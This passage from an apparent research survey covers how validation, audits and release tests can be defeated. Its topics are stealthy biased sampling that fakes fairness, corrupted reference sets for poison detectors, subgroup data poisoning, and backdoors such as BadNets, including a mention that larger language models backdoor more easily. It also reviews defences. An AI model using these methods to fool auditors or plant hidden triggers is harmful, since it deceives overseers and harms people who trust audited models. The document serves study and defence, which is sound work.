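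The simplest fraud is for the company to sort its records into four bins by group and decision, then draw a quota from each bin that makes the approval rates equal. This can distort other features of the sample. For example, adding rejected applicants from the favoured group may make the published incomes in that group look too low. Stealthily biased sampling meets the same quotas while keeping the sample as close as possible to an honest one.

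In an honest sample of $K$ records from a pool of $N$, each record has the same chance of selection, $K/N$. Call this honest distribution $\nu$. The attacker looks for another distribution $\mu$ that meets the quotas and has the smallest Wasserstein distance from $\nu$:

$$\min_{\mu}\; W(\mu,\nu), \qquad W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} d(x_i,x_j)\,\pi_{ij}.$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability moved from record $i$ to record $j$, and $d(x_i,x_j)$ measures how different the two records' features are. Replacing a poor applicant with a rich one therefore takes much more work than replacing an applicant with a nearly identical one.

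Fukuchi and colleagues solve this as a minimum-cost flow problem, which planners use to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network. $K$ units of flow leave a source and enter the four bins, up to each bin's quota. Each record can receive at most one unit from its bin, so the attacker never uses a record more than once. The flow then moves from the chosen records to the places they would fill in an honest sample, at a cost equal to the difference in features. The minimum-cost flow of all $K$ units gives the probability of selecting each record. Standard software finds it within seconds for pools of up to a few thousand records.

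To analyse how well the disguise works, Fukuchi and colleagues borrow a game from cryptography. A coin flip decides whether the detector receives an honest or a biased sample, and the detector has to say which it is. The detector's advantage is the distance between the probability of a correct answer and 1/2. They consider a detector who knows the honest distribution exactly and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Under their assumptions, the advantage is at most

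$$\frac{K^{1/r}\,W(\mu^K,\nu^K)}{C^{1/r}}+4K!\left(\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{K}\right)^{K}.$$

$W(\mu^K,\nu^K)$ is a Wasserstein distance between whole samples of $K$ records, TV measures how far the quotas are from the honest proportions, and $r$ and $C$ describe how thinly the honest data are spread. The factorial term shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. The remaining part depends on the Wasserstein distance, which the attacker has made as small as the quotas allow.

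Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that any realistic detector, who knows less than this ideal one, would find the fraud even harder to spot. That follows only for detectors who use the KS test, and another test might do better. The factor $K^{1/r}$ also grows with the sample size, so the guarantee weakens as the company publishes more records, unless the distance falls.

In the first experiment, 1,000 loan applicants belong to two groups of about equal size, with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approves applicants with incomes above 0.3 in the favoured group and above 0.5 in the other, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The attacker publishes 200 applicants, using quotas that aim for 60% approved in each group. The detector uses KS tests to compare their incomes with those of 200 fresh applicants, both overall and within each group. Over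 100 runs, the gap in the published samples fell below 10 points, and each test flagged about 5% of the samples, which is the share of honest samples that a test at the 5% significance level would flag by chance. When the attacker filled the quotas without the disguise, the tests within each group flagged more samples.

The attack succeeds partly because the samples are small. In the favoured group, every rejected applicant has an income below 0.3, so a sample with 40% rejected instead of 30% must contain too many low incomes. Whichever applicants the attacker chooses, the biased and true income distributions in that group differ by at least 0.1 at some point. The KS test needs a gap of about 0.19 to flag the sample when there are about 100 group members on each side, but only about 0.06 when there are 1,000, so it would usually detect the fraud with the larger samples.

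Larger samples don't help against a lender whose decisions are partly random. If two applicants with the same income can receive different answers, the attacker can publish whichever one helps meet the quota without changing the distribution of incomes. Fukuchi and colleagues found that such a lender could show almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% without raising suspicion, while the lender with fixed rules could do so only at 60%.

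The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose an insider draws a validation set from a pool of 50,000 records, of which 1,000 belong to subgroup G, and the model gets only 400 of those right. The insider can fill G's 200 places in the validation set entirely from the 400. The model's measured accuracy in G is then 100% instead of 40%, so it would pass even a separate threshold for G. This selection is easier to detect when the errors share a recorded feature. If the model fails on every night-time photograph, leaving those out visibly changes the mix, but the mix can stay the same if the photographs it gets wrong have the same recorded features as those it gets right.

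Two experiments with real data gave similar results. One used COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it tended to rate black defendants as higher risk than white defendants. Fukuchi and colleagues took 5,278 records from Broward County, Florida, gave 1,278 to the detector, and selected 2,000 of the remaining 4,000 to publish. When they set the share of medium and high scores at 60% for both races, the published sample was no further from the detector's records than a random sample would be, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

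They also used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people in which about 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. They trained classifiers on 10,000 records, and the classifiers learned to favour men. They then applied the classifiers to another 20,000 records, published 2,000 of those, and gave the detector the dataset's other 18,842 records. Stealthy selection again reduced the gap between the sexes and kept the sample close to a random one. In both experiments the detector compared only distances, because the available statistical tests for several features at once were too weak to be useful.

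Throughout these experiments, the detector has independent records but doesn't know what the company would decide about them. A detector who could apply the lender's rule to 200 new applicants would expect approval rates of 70% and 50%. That gap is about three times its standard error, so the detector would probably find the unfairness without examining the published sample. Dual-source validation has the same advantage because it scores a model on two independently collected sets.

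*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how much manipulation a given test can miss. Its fairness measure is disparate impact, the rate of positive decisions in one group divided by the rate in another. The method changes a dataset as little as possible until this ratio looks compliant, then draws samples from the altered data and checks whether statistical tests can distinguish them from the original. The paper reports the highest ratio each kind of manipulation reached undetected when a company submits 10% of its data. Auditors can use such a limit to decide how large a sample to demand and how much to trust a result that barely passes.

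### Contaminating a trusted reference set

Some checks look for signs of poisoning instead of low accuracy, and many of them need a trusted reference set, a small collection of examples that the developer assumes to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed that these checks can fail badly when someone has corrupted the reference set. The defences it tested all protect against poisoned training data, so the
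 experiments were not attacks on an accuracy gate.

They put poisoned examples into the reference sets of five defences:

| Defence and measure | Result with a clean set | Poisoned examples added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones (AUC) | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% |
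| Neural Cleanse: success of a backdoor after attempted removal | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: success of a backdoor after attempted removal | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on data with wrong labels | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image among 100 made the frequency detector find fewer than half of the poisoned images, which is worse than a coin toss. I-BAU lost most of its effect, since the backdoor used in the Neural Cleanse and I-BAU tests succeeds 97.4% of the time without any defence. Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% of poisoned points, but only the I-BAU result, at 0.8%, is below that threshold. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy at 20%.

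MNTD is the closest of the five to a release test, because it classifies a finished model as clean or backdoored. It uses the reference set to train hundreds of small models, half of them with backdoors, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation and 50% means guessing. If a developer ran MNTD before release with 10 bad examples in the reference set, the result would be not much better than chance.

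MW-Net comes closest to a test of flipped validation labels. It uses a reference set to weight each training example. When 20 of the 100 reference labels were wrong, the resulting model was less accurate, but still better than the 70% accurate model trained with no defence. In this experiment the wrong labels damaged the model and a clean test set revealed the damage, whereas flipped labels in a release test would hide damage that already exists. Their effect on the score is easy to calculate, but it is uncertain whether a reviewer would notice them.

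Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can find poisoned images, using 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They applied 16 kinds of attack to sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 100 images in each set, and had three inspectors examine each set. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, about 11% when it changed both pixels and labels, and more than 86% when it changed only pixels. Random guessing would miss about 90%. The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images as poisoned.

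Human review would therefore remove most flipped labels but might not make a reference set clean enough. At those error rates, review would cut contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both pixels and labels, which is still above the 1% that disabled the frequency detector, and only to about 9.5% for attacks that change pixels alone. Reviewers would probably also miss most hypocritical examples, which have correct labels and faint pixel changes, although the study didn't include any. The images were only 32 pixels square, and reviewers might do better with larger ones.

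### Finding clean examples in poisoned data

Automated methods can also fail to pick out clean examples. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods that rank examples by how unusual they look, using each to select the 1,000 least suspicious images in a poisoned dataset. None was reliable across attacks, and several did worse than random selection. Against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves the labels correct, one method selected only poisoned images from the class under attack.

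Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that poisoned examples follow a different pattern from clean ones. A model that learns from the clean part of a dataset should therefore do badly on the poisoned part. Meta-Sift looks for the division of the dataset $D$ that makes this contrast as large as possible:

$$B^*=\arg\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta^*(B),z),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z).$$

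$B$ is the part used for training, $\theta^*(B)$ is the model that results, and $L$ is its loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example $z$. $B$ must also contain at least half of the data, on the assumption that most examples are clean. Trying every division would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts it. It repeats the process several times with randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the examples with the highest averages in each class.

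In tests by Zeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them under each of 12 attacks. In one backdoor test, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poisoned images when it used the selected images as its reference set, compared with 89.3% using a truly clean set and 44.9% using a randomly chosen one. Larger selections eventually include poisoned images. In a dataset of 39,209 traffic-sign images, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean ones when the attack had flipped labels, but against Narcissus it stayed precise only up to about 2,000.

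A poison detector can use a selection like this, but the selection would probably make a poor validation set. Meta-Sift takes the same number of examples from each class and keeps those with the highest weights, so its selection may not resemble the data a model receives in real use. Genuine records from a rare subgroup may also follow a different pattern from other records. If Meta-Sift discarded them for that reason, a release test that used the remaining records would miss failures in that subgroup.

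Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a defence that uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data. They argue that an inspection careful enough to certify some examples as clean will also confirm some as poisoned, and that existing defences don't use the poisoned ones. Known poisoned examples show what the particular attack looks like, which can't be learned from clean examples alone. On CIFAR-10, SAGE needs only two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned images, 22 in total.

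SAGE uses a neural network, trained on a separate dataset, to measure how similar two images are. It then scores each unverified training image $i$ against the verified set $V$:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in V}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in V}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or about 9%, so SAGE removes only images that are much closer to the known poisoned ones than to the clean ones.

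Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. Each attack placed 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which roughly a third to a half were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, whereas two of them had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials without a defence. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, and in the worst case it reduced the attack's success from 94% to 46%.

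The comparison with Meta-Sift is less informative than it looks, because Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to choose a small clean set, which is easier than finding nearly every poisoned image among 50,000. Han and colleagues instead used it as a filter. They discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, which removed at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

The choice of verified clean images mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when Han and colleagues spread the verified images evenly over the classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them at random. A category with no verified example is at greater risk of losing genuine records. Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on training data, but this risk would be a serious drawback if a developer used the method to clean a validation set with small subgroups.

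SAGE also relies on the known poisoned images resembling the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Han and colleagues leave this for future work, and they did not test what happens if an inspector certifies a poisoned image as clean. One such mistake would contaminate 5% of SAGE's 20 clean examples. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a smaller share disabled four of the five defences.

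## Experiments that poison training data and leave the validation score intact

An attacker who can't access the validation set may still be able to poison the training data. The validation score is then correct but can still lead to a bad release. The attacker may confine the damage to a subgroup that makes up 1% of the records, or to inputs that the validation set doesn't contain. Researchers who design such attacks usually report that accuracy stays about the same, but the changes they report range from a slight improvement to a loss of 14 percentage points. A release gate could catch the larger losses.

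### Poisoning one subgroup

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who adds mislabelled records to the training data so that the model fails on one subgroup and works normally elsewhere. They measure success with two numbers. Let $f$ be the model that the developer would have trained on clean data, $f_p$ the model trained on the poisoned data, and $G$ the subgroup:

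$$T=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]-\Pr[f(x)\neq y\mid x\in G],$$

$$C=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid x\notin G]-\Pr[f(x)\neq y\mid x\notin G].$$

The target damage $T$ is the rise in the error rate inside the subgroup, and the collateral damage $C$ is the rise outside it. The attacker wants a large $T$ and a small $C$. If the subgroup's share of the validation set is $w$, the overall score falls by $wT+(1-w)C$. Jagielski and colleagues calculate both numbers on test records that are absent from the training data and unavailable to the attacker, so a high $T$ means the failure extends to new members of the subgroup.

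The attacker in these experiments is fairly weak. They can add training records but can't remove or edit existing ones, don't know which records the developer has collected, and never see the finished model. They do have a separate sample from the same population and enough computing power to train a similar model, and in most of the experiments they know the model's architecture.

Jagielski and colleagues give the attacker two ways of choosing a subgroup. FeatureMatch selects everyone who shares certain recorded features, such as a combination of race, gender and education. ClusterMatch doesn't need these annotations. The attacker trains a model on the separate sample, then runs a standard clustering algorithm on the model's internal representations to group similar records. The main experiments used 100 groups. Clusters based on the model's last layer were easier to attack than clusters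 based on the raw images. With a small image classifier, the five worst-hit last-layer clusters lost 32.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 for the five worst-hit raw-image clusters.

The attacker then takes members of the chosen subgroup from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. This is label flipping, one of the oldest kinds of poisoning. The damage outside the subgroup stays low only if the subgroup is distinct enough for the model to learn a separate rule for it.

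The table shows the results for large neural networks when the attacker adds one poisoned record for each genuine member of the subgroup. UTKFace contains face photographs, which the networks classify by gender, and IMDB contains film reviews, which they classify as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Accuracy with clean training data | Target damage, worst subgroup | Target damage, mean of ten worst | Collateral damage, mean of five worst |
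|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 73.8 points | 51.8 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace | 96.3% | 50.0 points | 32.9 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB | 91.3% | 20.4 points | 8.0 points | 0.5 points |

Jagielski and colleagues raised the error rate on the CIFAR-10 subgroup by 74 percentage points with only 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images. On UTKFace, 29 poisoned images raised the subgroup's error rate by 50 points. On IMDB, doubling the number of poisoned reviews raised the worst damage to 50.6 points, while collateral damage was at most one point.

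An average cluster holds 1% of the images, so a 74-point loss in one cluster lowers the overall CIFAR-10 score by about 0.7 points. Typical collateral damage would lower it by another 1.3 points, for a total of about two, most of it from images outside that cluster. For UTKFace, the same calculation gives a drop of about 3.4 points, from 96.3% to about 93%. A release threshold of 95% would block that model, although the developer couldn't tell from the overall score which faces it misclassifies.

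The headline figures are also the worst of many results. A subgroup with 29 faces in the training data would have about 25 in the test set, so a 50-point rise there means about a dozen extra mistakes. The damage measured in the worst of 100 small clusters will also be overstated, partly by chance. The averages over ten subgroups are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. On Adult, a dataset of incomes, with two poisoned records for each genuine one, the worst cluster lost 66.7 points and the worst group defined by recorded features lost 25. Attacks on groups defined by recorded features can still do serious harm, as when accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Clusters are harder to describe, so a developer who lists subgroups by race, age or gender might miss one, such as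 a cluster of faces that was mainly but not entirely older white men.

Knowing the target model's architecture helps the attacker considerably. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different type of network from the one under attack to find the CIFAR-10 clusters, the damage to most of the worst-hit subgroups dropped to 15 or 16 points.

### What the impossibility result assumes

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms can't resist this attack. They assume a population of $k$ non-overlapping subgroups, two possible labels, and an algorithm that knows which subgroup each record belongs to. The algorithm gives everyone in a subgroup the most common label among that subgroup's training records, which minimises the number of errors on those records.

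Under these assumptions, an attacker needs to add no more than $n/k$ records to any training set of $n$ records to leave the algorithm with at most an even chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data. The smallest of the $k$ subgroups has at most $n/k$ records, and the attacker adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. The two labels then appear equally often in that subgroup, and nothing in the data indicates which half is genuine.

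If one subgroup is much rarer than the others, the attacker needs far fewer records than the $n/k$ limit. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 training records and five subgroups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. The limit is 200 records, but 20 would be enough with a probability above 99%.

Real models fit the assumptions only loosely. Earlier theoretical work had shown that nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training records, make this kind of local decision. It had also suggested that neural networks do the same. But in the experiments no subgroup fell to 0% accuracy, even when poisoned records outnumbered genuine ones two to one, so the networks must also have learned something from records outside the subgroup.

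The theorem applies to training, not testing. An honest validation set contains correctly labelled members of the subgroup, and their labels would break the tie. Jagielski and colleagues accept this and suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack. But someone would have to know in advance which subgroups to annotate, and collecting the data would be expensive.

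### Defences that try to remove the poison

Jagielski and colleagues tested five existing defences. TRIM trains a model, discards the training records on which it does worst, and repeats. ILTM does the same for neural networks, so they tested the two as one defence. SEVER discards records that pull the model's parameters in an unusual direction. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which other researchers designed against backdoors, look for small groups of records that the network represents unusually.

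The table gives the target damage in four UTKFace subgroups when the attacker added two poisoned images for each genuine one. Jagielski and colleagues ran TRIM and SEVER with the exact number of poisoned images, which a developer wouldn't know.

| Defence | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Subgroup 3 | Subgroup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 points | 31 points | 29 points | 24 points |
| TRIM | −2 points | 6 points | 19 points | 26 points |
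| SEVER | 17 points | 17 points | 18 points | 18 points |

TRIM repaired the first subgroup completely and made the fourth slightly worse. It can backfire, as in a small artificial example where a subgroup has 20 genuine records and 30 poisoned ones. The model learns the attacker's label, so the genuine records have the higher loss, and TRIM discards them and keeps the poisoned ones.

The other two defences did little to reduce the damage. Activation clustering found every poisoned image in one UTKFace test, but it removed 25.7% of the training set in total, including so much genuine data that the target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poisoned images, and the damage rose to 29 points. On the film reviews, neither method changed the damage by more than three points.

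### Larger models and subgroup poisoning

Poisoning usually harmed the large networks in these experiments more than the small ones. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Fragile Giants* with 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets: Adult, CivilComments (internet comments) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). Their attacker changes the labels of existing training records instead of adding new records. At the strongest setting used on all three datasets, two thirds of the labels in the subgroup are wrong.

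At that setting, the average target damage was higher in the largest model than in the smallest by 89% on Adult, 45% on CivilComments and 22% on CelebA, in relative terms. When half of the labels were wrong, the relative differences were 82%, 27% and zero. The effect of model size therefore depends on both the data and the strength of the attack.

Gupta and colleagues explain the pattern by memorisation. A model with few parameters has to use much the same rule for similar records, so correctly labelled neighbours limit the poison's effect. A larger model can learn an exception for the subgroup. On a CivilComments subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments on Buddhist themes, the smallest language model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

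The attack hardly worked on the very smallest subgroups with any model. The impossibility proof targets the smallest subgroup because attacking it takes the fewest records, but the proof assumes that the model treats all members of the subgroup alike. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real models don't extend the wrong label from a few poisoned records to new members of such a small group.

The experiments included only three sizes of image classifier, and the largest language model tested was DistilBERT, a compressed version of a 2018 model. Today's large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and their developers train them differently, so the trend may not hold for them.

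### Backdoors and the missing trigger

A subpopulation attack leaves evidence in an honest validation set, because the model gets the subgroup members in that set wrong, but a backdoor attack need not leave any. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first well-known demonstration of a backdoor attack on modern neural networks, in a scenario that includes a release test. A user sends training data and a network design to an outside company, which returns a trained model. The user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private validation set is at least $a^*$. To carry out the attack, the company must return a model that passes this test without seeing the validation set, and that gives a wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger the company chose.

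Gu and colleagues added images with a trigger and the wrong label to the training data. Their first trigger was a small bright mark in the corner of a handwritten digit image. One version of the attack aimed to make the network read every marked digit as the next one up. A network trained on clean data made errors on 0.50% of ordinary digits and the backdoored network on 0.48%, so a release test that selected the more accurate model would have selected the backdoored one. The backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of marked digits.

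They then trained a detector of American traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
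| Picture of a flower as trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A release threshold of 87% would pass all four models. A threshold of 90% would block two of the three backdoored ones, but for ordinary errors that would give the developer no reason to suspect a backdoor. In the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average doesn't show. A separate threshold for each type of sign could have caught this side effect, though the flower trigger did less damage of this kind.

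The validation set doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of its images contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of every digit image was dark, so the mark could never appear there by accident. A photograph of a stop sign with the right sticker is possible but very unlikely. Without the trigger, the backdoor adds no errors to the score, however many ordinary images the set contains. The developer could test for a backdoor directly only by guessing the trigger and adding it to some of the images. With Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, nobody without the secret key can do even that.

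Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one by Shen and colleagues, which poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify a whole class 99% of the time. A validation set would reveal that failure because it contains ordinary members of the class.

Backdoors can also survive when a developer adapts somebody else's model. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model adapted from a detector without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. A strengthened version of the backdoor lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell to 68.3%, so a comparison with the backdoor-free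 model would have given the developer some warning.

Model size also seems to matter for backdoors. In a 2024 study cited by Gupta and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues tested language models of various sizes and found that larger ones were generally easier to backdoor, except in the Gemma-2 family.

### Release rules for pooled data

Some organisations can't collect enough data alone. Several banks, for example, might pool their records on a server that they all trust and train one model, without seeing each other's customers. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied a release rule for this situation. The server trains a model $f_i$ on each party's own data and a joint model $f_*$ on everything. It then gives party $i$ the joint model only if

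$$\mathrm{Err}_i(f_*)<\mathrm{Err}_i(f_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_i$ is the error rate on that party's own validation set. Otherwise the party gets the model trained on its own data.

This rule protects the parties from a member that contributes obviously bad data, but a more careful attacker can get around it. Suppose pooling raises a bank's accuracy by two points. The bank will still accept the joint model if an attacker raises the error rate by nearly 50 points for 4% of its customers, because that lowers its overall accuracy by less than two points.

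Hayes and Ohrimenko imagine a malicious bank that teaches the joint model to reject mortgage applicants of a certain race or gender, so that those applicants turn to the malicious bank instead. The attacker alters some of its own training records to create a false link between a feature and a label. In the experiments, ten parties held equal shares of the training data. The attacker's goals included making the model predict that single men would default on credit-card payments and classify news articles containing the word "Computer" as articles about baseball.

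| False link | Rate of attacker's answer, clean data | Rate with 5% of records altered |
|---|---|---|
| Black people to low education (Adult) | 0% | 22% |
| Single men to default | 11% | 23% |
| "Computer" to baseball | 0% | 37% |
| "BMW" to baseball | 0% | 38% |

In every experiment, the joint model remained more accurate on validation data than a model trained on one party's records, so the server would have released it. The advantage shrank as the attacker altered more records. All the scores came from one shared validation set because the datasets were too small to give each party its own. Smaller private sets would give noisier comparisons.

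Hayes and Ohrimenko then tried three simple checks. Calculating validation precision separately for each label exposed the attack on Adult when 10% of the training records were altered, but the signal weakened when fewer were. Precision varied too much between the 20 news topics for this check to be useful there. Statistical tests comparing the parties' data detected the attack when the attacker had altered more than 5% of its own records, but failed at 1%. Honest banks with different customers could also fail such a test. The third check was to train a model without one party's data and measure how well it predicted that party's records. Leaving a party out made almost no difference when the altered records were 1% to 8% of the training set, and the check required a new model for every party.

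None of these checks measures accuracy for single men or for articles that contain a given word. The victims' validation sets would normally include examples of both, so a release test for the affected subgroup might detect the attack if someone had thought to add one.

Their own defence trains a second model to predict, from the first model's answers, which party supplied a record. The first model learns to do its task while making that prediction as hard as possible. A false link that only one party's data supports would help the second model, so training discourages the first model from using it. On the Adult dataset, the defended model gave the attacker's answer about as often as a model trained on one honest party's data. The defence reduced the attack's success even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

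The method can't distinguish a false pattern from a true one that appears in only one party's data. If only one bank serves a region where the signs of default really are different, the joint model may learn to ignore those signs. Hayes and Ohrimenko tested one such case by dividing the Adult dataset by occupation, so that each party's data differed. Validation accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%, but that is an overall average and could hide a larger loss in one occupation.

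### Tuning on a trusted set that the attacker can see

A developer can also use a clean validation set to make training more resistant to poison. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, examined this for regularisation, which penalises large parameters. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strong the penalty is. If it is too low, a few poisoned records can change the model a lot, but if it is too high, the model can't learn enough from clean data.

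The developer has a small trusted validation set $D_{\text{val}}$ and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker can read this set but can't change it, and chooses the poisoned training records $D_p$ that give the highest loss:

$$\min_{\lambda}\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},w^*),\qquad w^*\in\arg\min_{w} L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\lambda,w).$$

Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the remaining clean training data, and $w^*$ is the model parameters that training produces. The attacker also knows the training data, the type of model and how the developer picks $\lambda$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues admit that this much knowledge is unrealistic in most cases, but they assume it to find the worst that could happen.

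In the experiments, the training set had 5,000 images and the trusted set had 500 or 1,000. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training images. With logistic regression, a simple classifier, the error rate on a separate test set rose sharply when the developer used no regularisation or kept the regularisation strength $\lambda$ fixed at a value chosen on clean data. When the developer chose $\lambda$ again on the trusted set, the error rose only moderately, and the model lost little accuracy when there was no attack. The best $\lambda$ increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off.

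Cross-validation, a common method that repeatedly splits one pool of data into training and validation parts, doesn't give the same protection, because if the pool is poisoned, the validation parts are too.

When the developer tuned $\lambda$, the test error was higher with a larger trusted set on two of the three datasets and lower on the third. The attacker also uses this set to design the poison, and poison designed for a small set may be less effective on new data. The result would probably change if the attacker couldn't read the set, since only the developer would then gain from the extra records.

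This attack raises the overall error, so a score on untampered validation data shows the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't study attacks on a subgroup. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ to minimise the overall loss has little reason to choose a value that protects a subgroup making up 1% of the records.

### Damage that appears when the input is noisy

Validation images are often cleaner than the images a model receives in use. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker makes faint changes to the training images and leaves the labels correct. The resulting model should do well on ordinary validation images but fail when fog, rain, poor light or a deliberate alteration changes the input slightly.

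The attack works on the curvature of the model's loss. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss on an image $x$ and $h$ is a small change to the image, then

$$\ell(x+h)-\ell(x)\approx\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}h+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}Hh,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the slope of the loss and $H$, the Hessian matrix, describes how quickly that slope changes. An ordinary validation score depends on the model's answer at $x$ itself. A model can have a low loss there and a very large $H$, and then even a small $h$ can raise the loss enough to change the answer. He and colleagues design the changes to the training images so that the model learns to fit them with high curvature.

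On TinyImageNet, poisoning lowered the accuracy of three types of network by 0 to 1 point. The loss was 4 to 7 points on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 5 to 14 points on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the clean and poisoned models as almost equally accurate, which is true only of TinyImageNet. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, including accuracy on images with added random noise.

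| Network | Ordinary images, clean training | Ordinary images, poisoned training | Noisy images, clean training | Noisy images, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

The noise experiment therefore used models that a reasonable release test might have blocked. On TinyImageNet, where the attack barely changed the validation score, He and colleagues instead measured the damage with images altered deliberately to fool the model. ResNet-18's validation accuracy stayed at 72%, but the smallest alteration that one method needed to fool it fell from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%. The model had become easier to attack, but this doesn't show how often it would fail in fog or rain.

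The attacker in these experiments has access to the entire training set, a much stronger position than being able to insert 126 images. But the attacker doesn't need to know which network the developer will use. The changes that He and colleagues generated with one network, VGG16, also affected the other networks in the table.

A developer could look for this damage by adding noise to copies of the validation images and setting a second threshold for them. ResNet-18 loses 21 points under noise after clean training and 35 after poisoned training. To set the threshold between those figures, the developer would need to know how an unpoisoned model behaves, which requires some training data that the attacker hasn't touched.

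## Flawed validation data and misleading scores in real evaluations

Researchers have found many faults in the data used in real evaluations. Where they have traced the cause, it was almost always an accident, such as a careless label or a badly written test. These accidents show how long a faulty test set can stay in use before anyone notices. They also make deliberate tampering harder to recognise, because a tampered test set may look much like one with accidental errors.

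### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Researchers have long known that training labels contain mistakes, but they often assumed that test labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong.

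Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to decide which ones to check. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. From these estimates they worked out how often people confuse each class with each of the others (a tiger is more likely to get the label "cheetah" than "CD player"), and so roughly how many errors the set contained. They then flagged that number of examples, starting with the lowest values of

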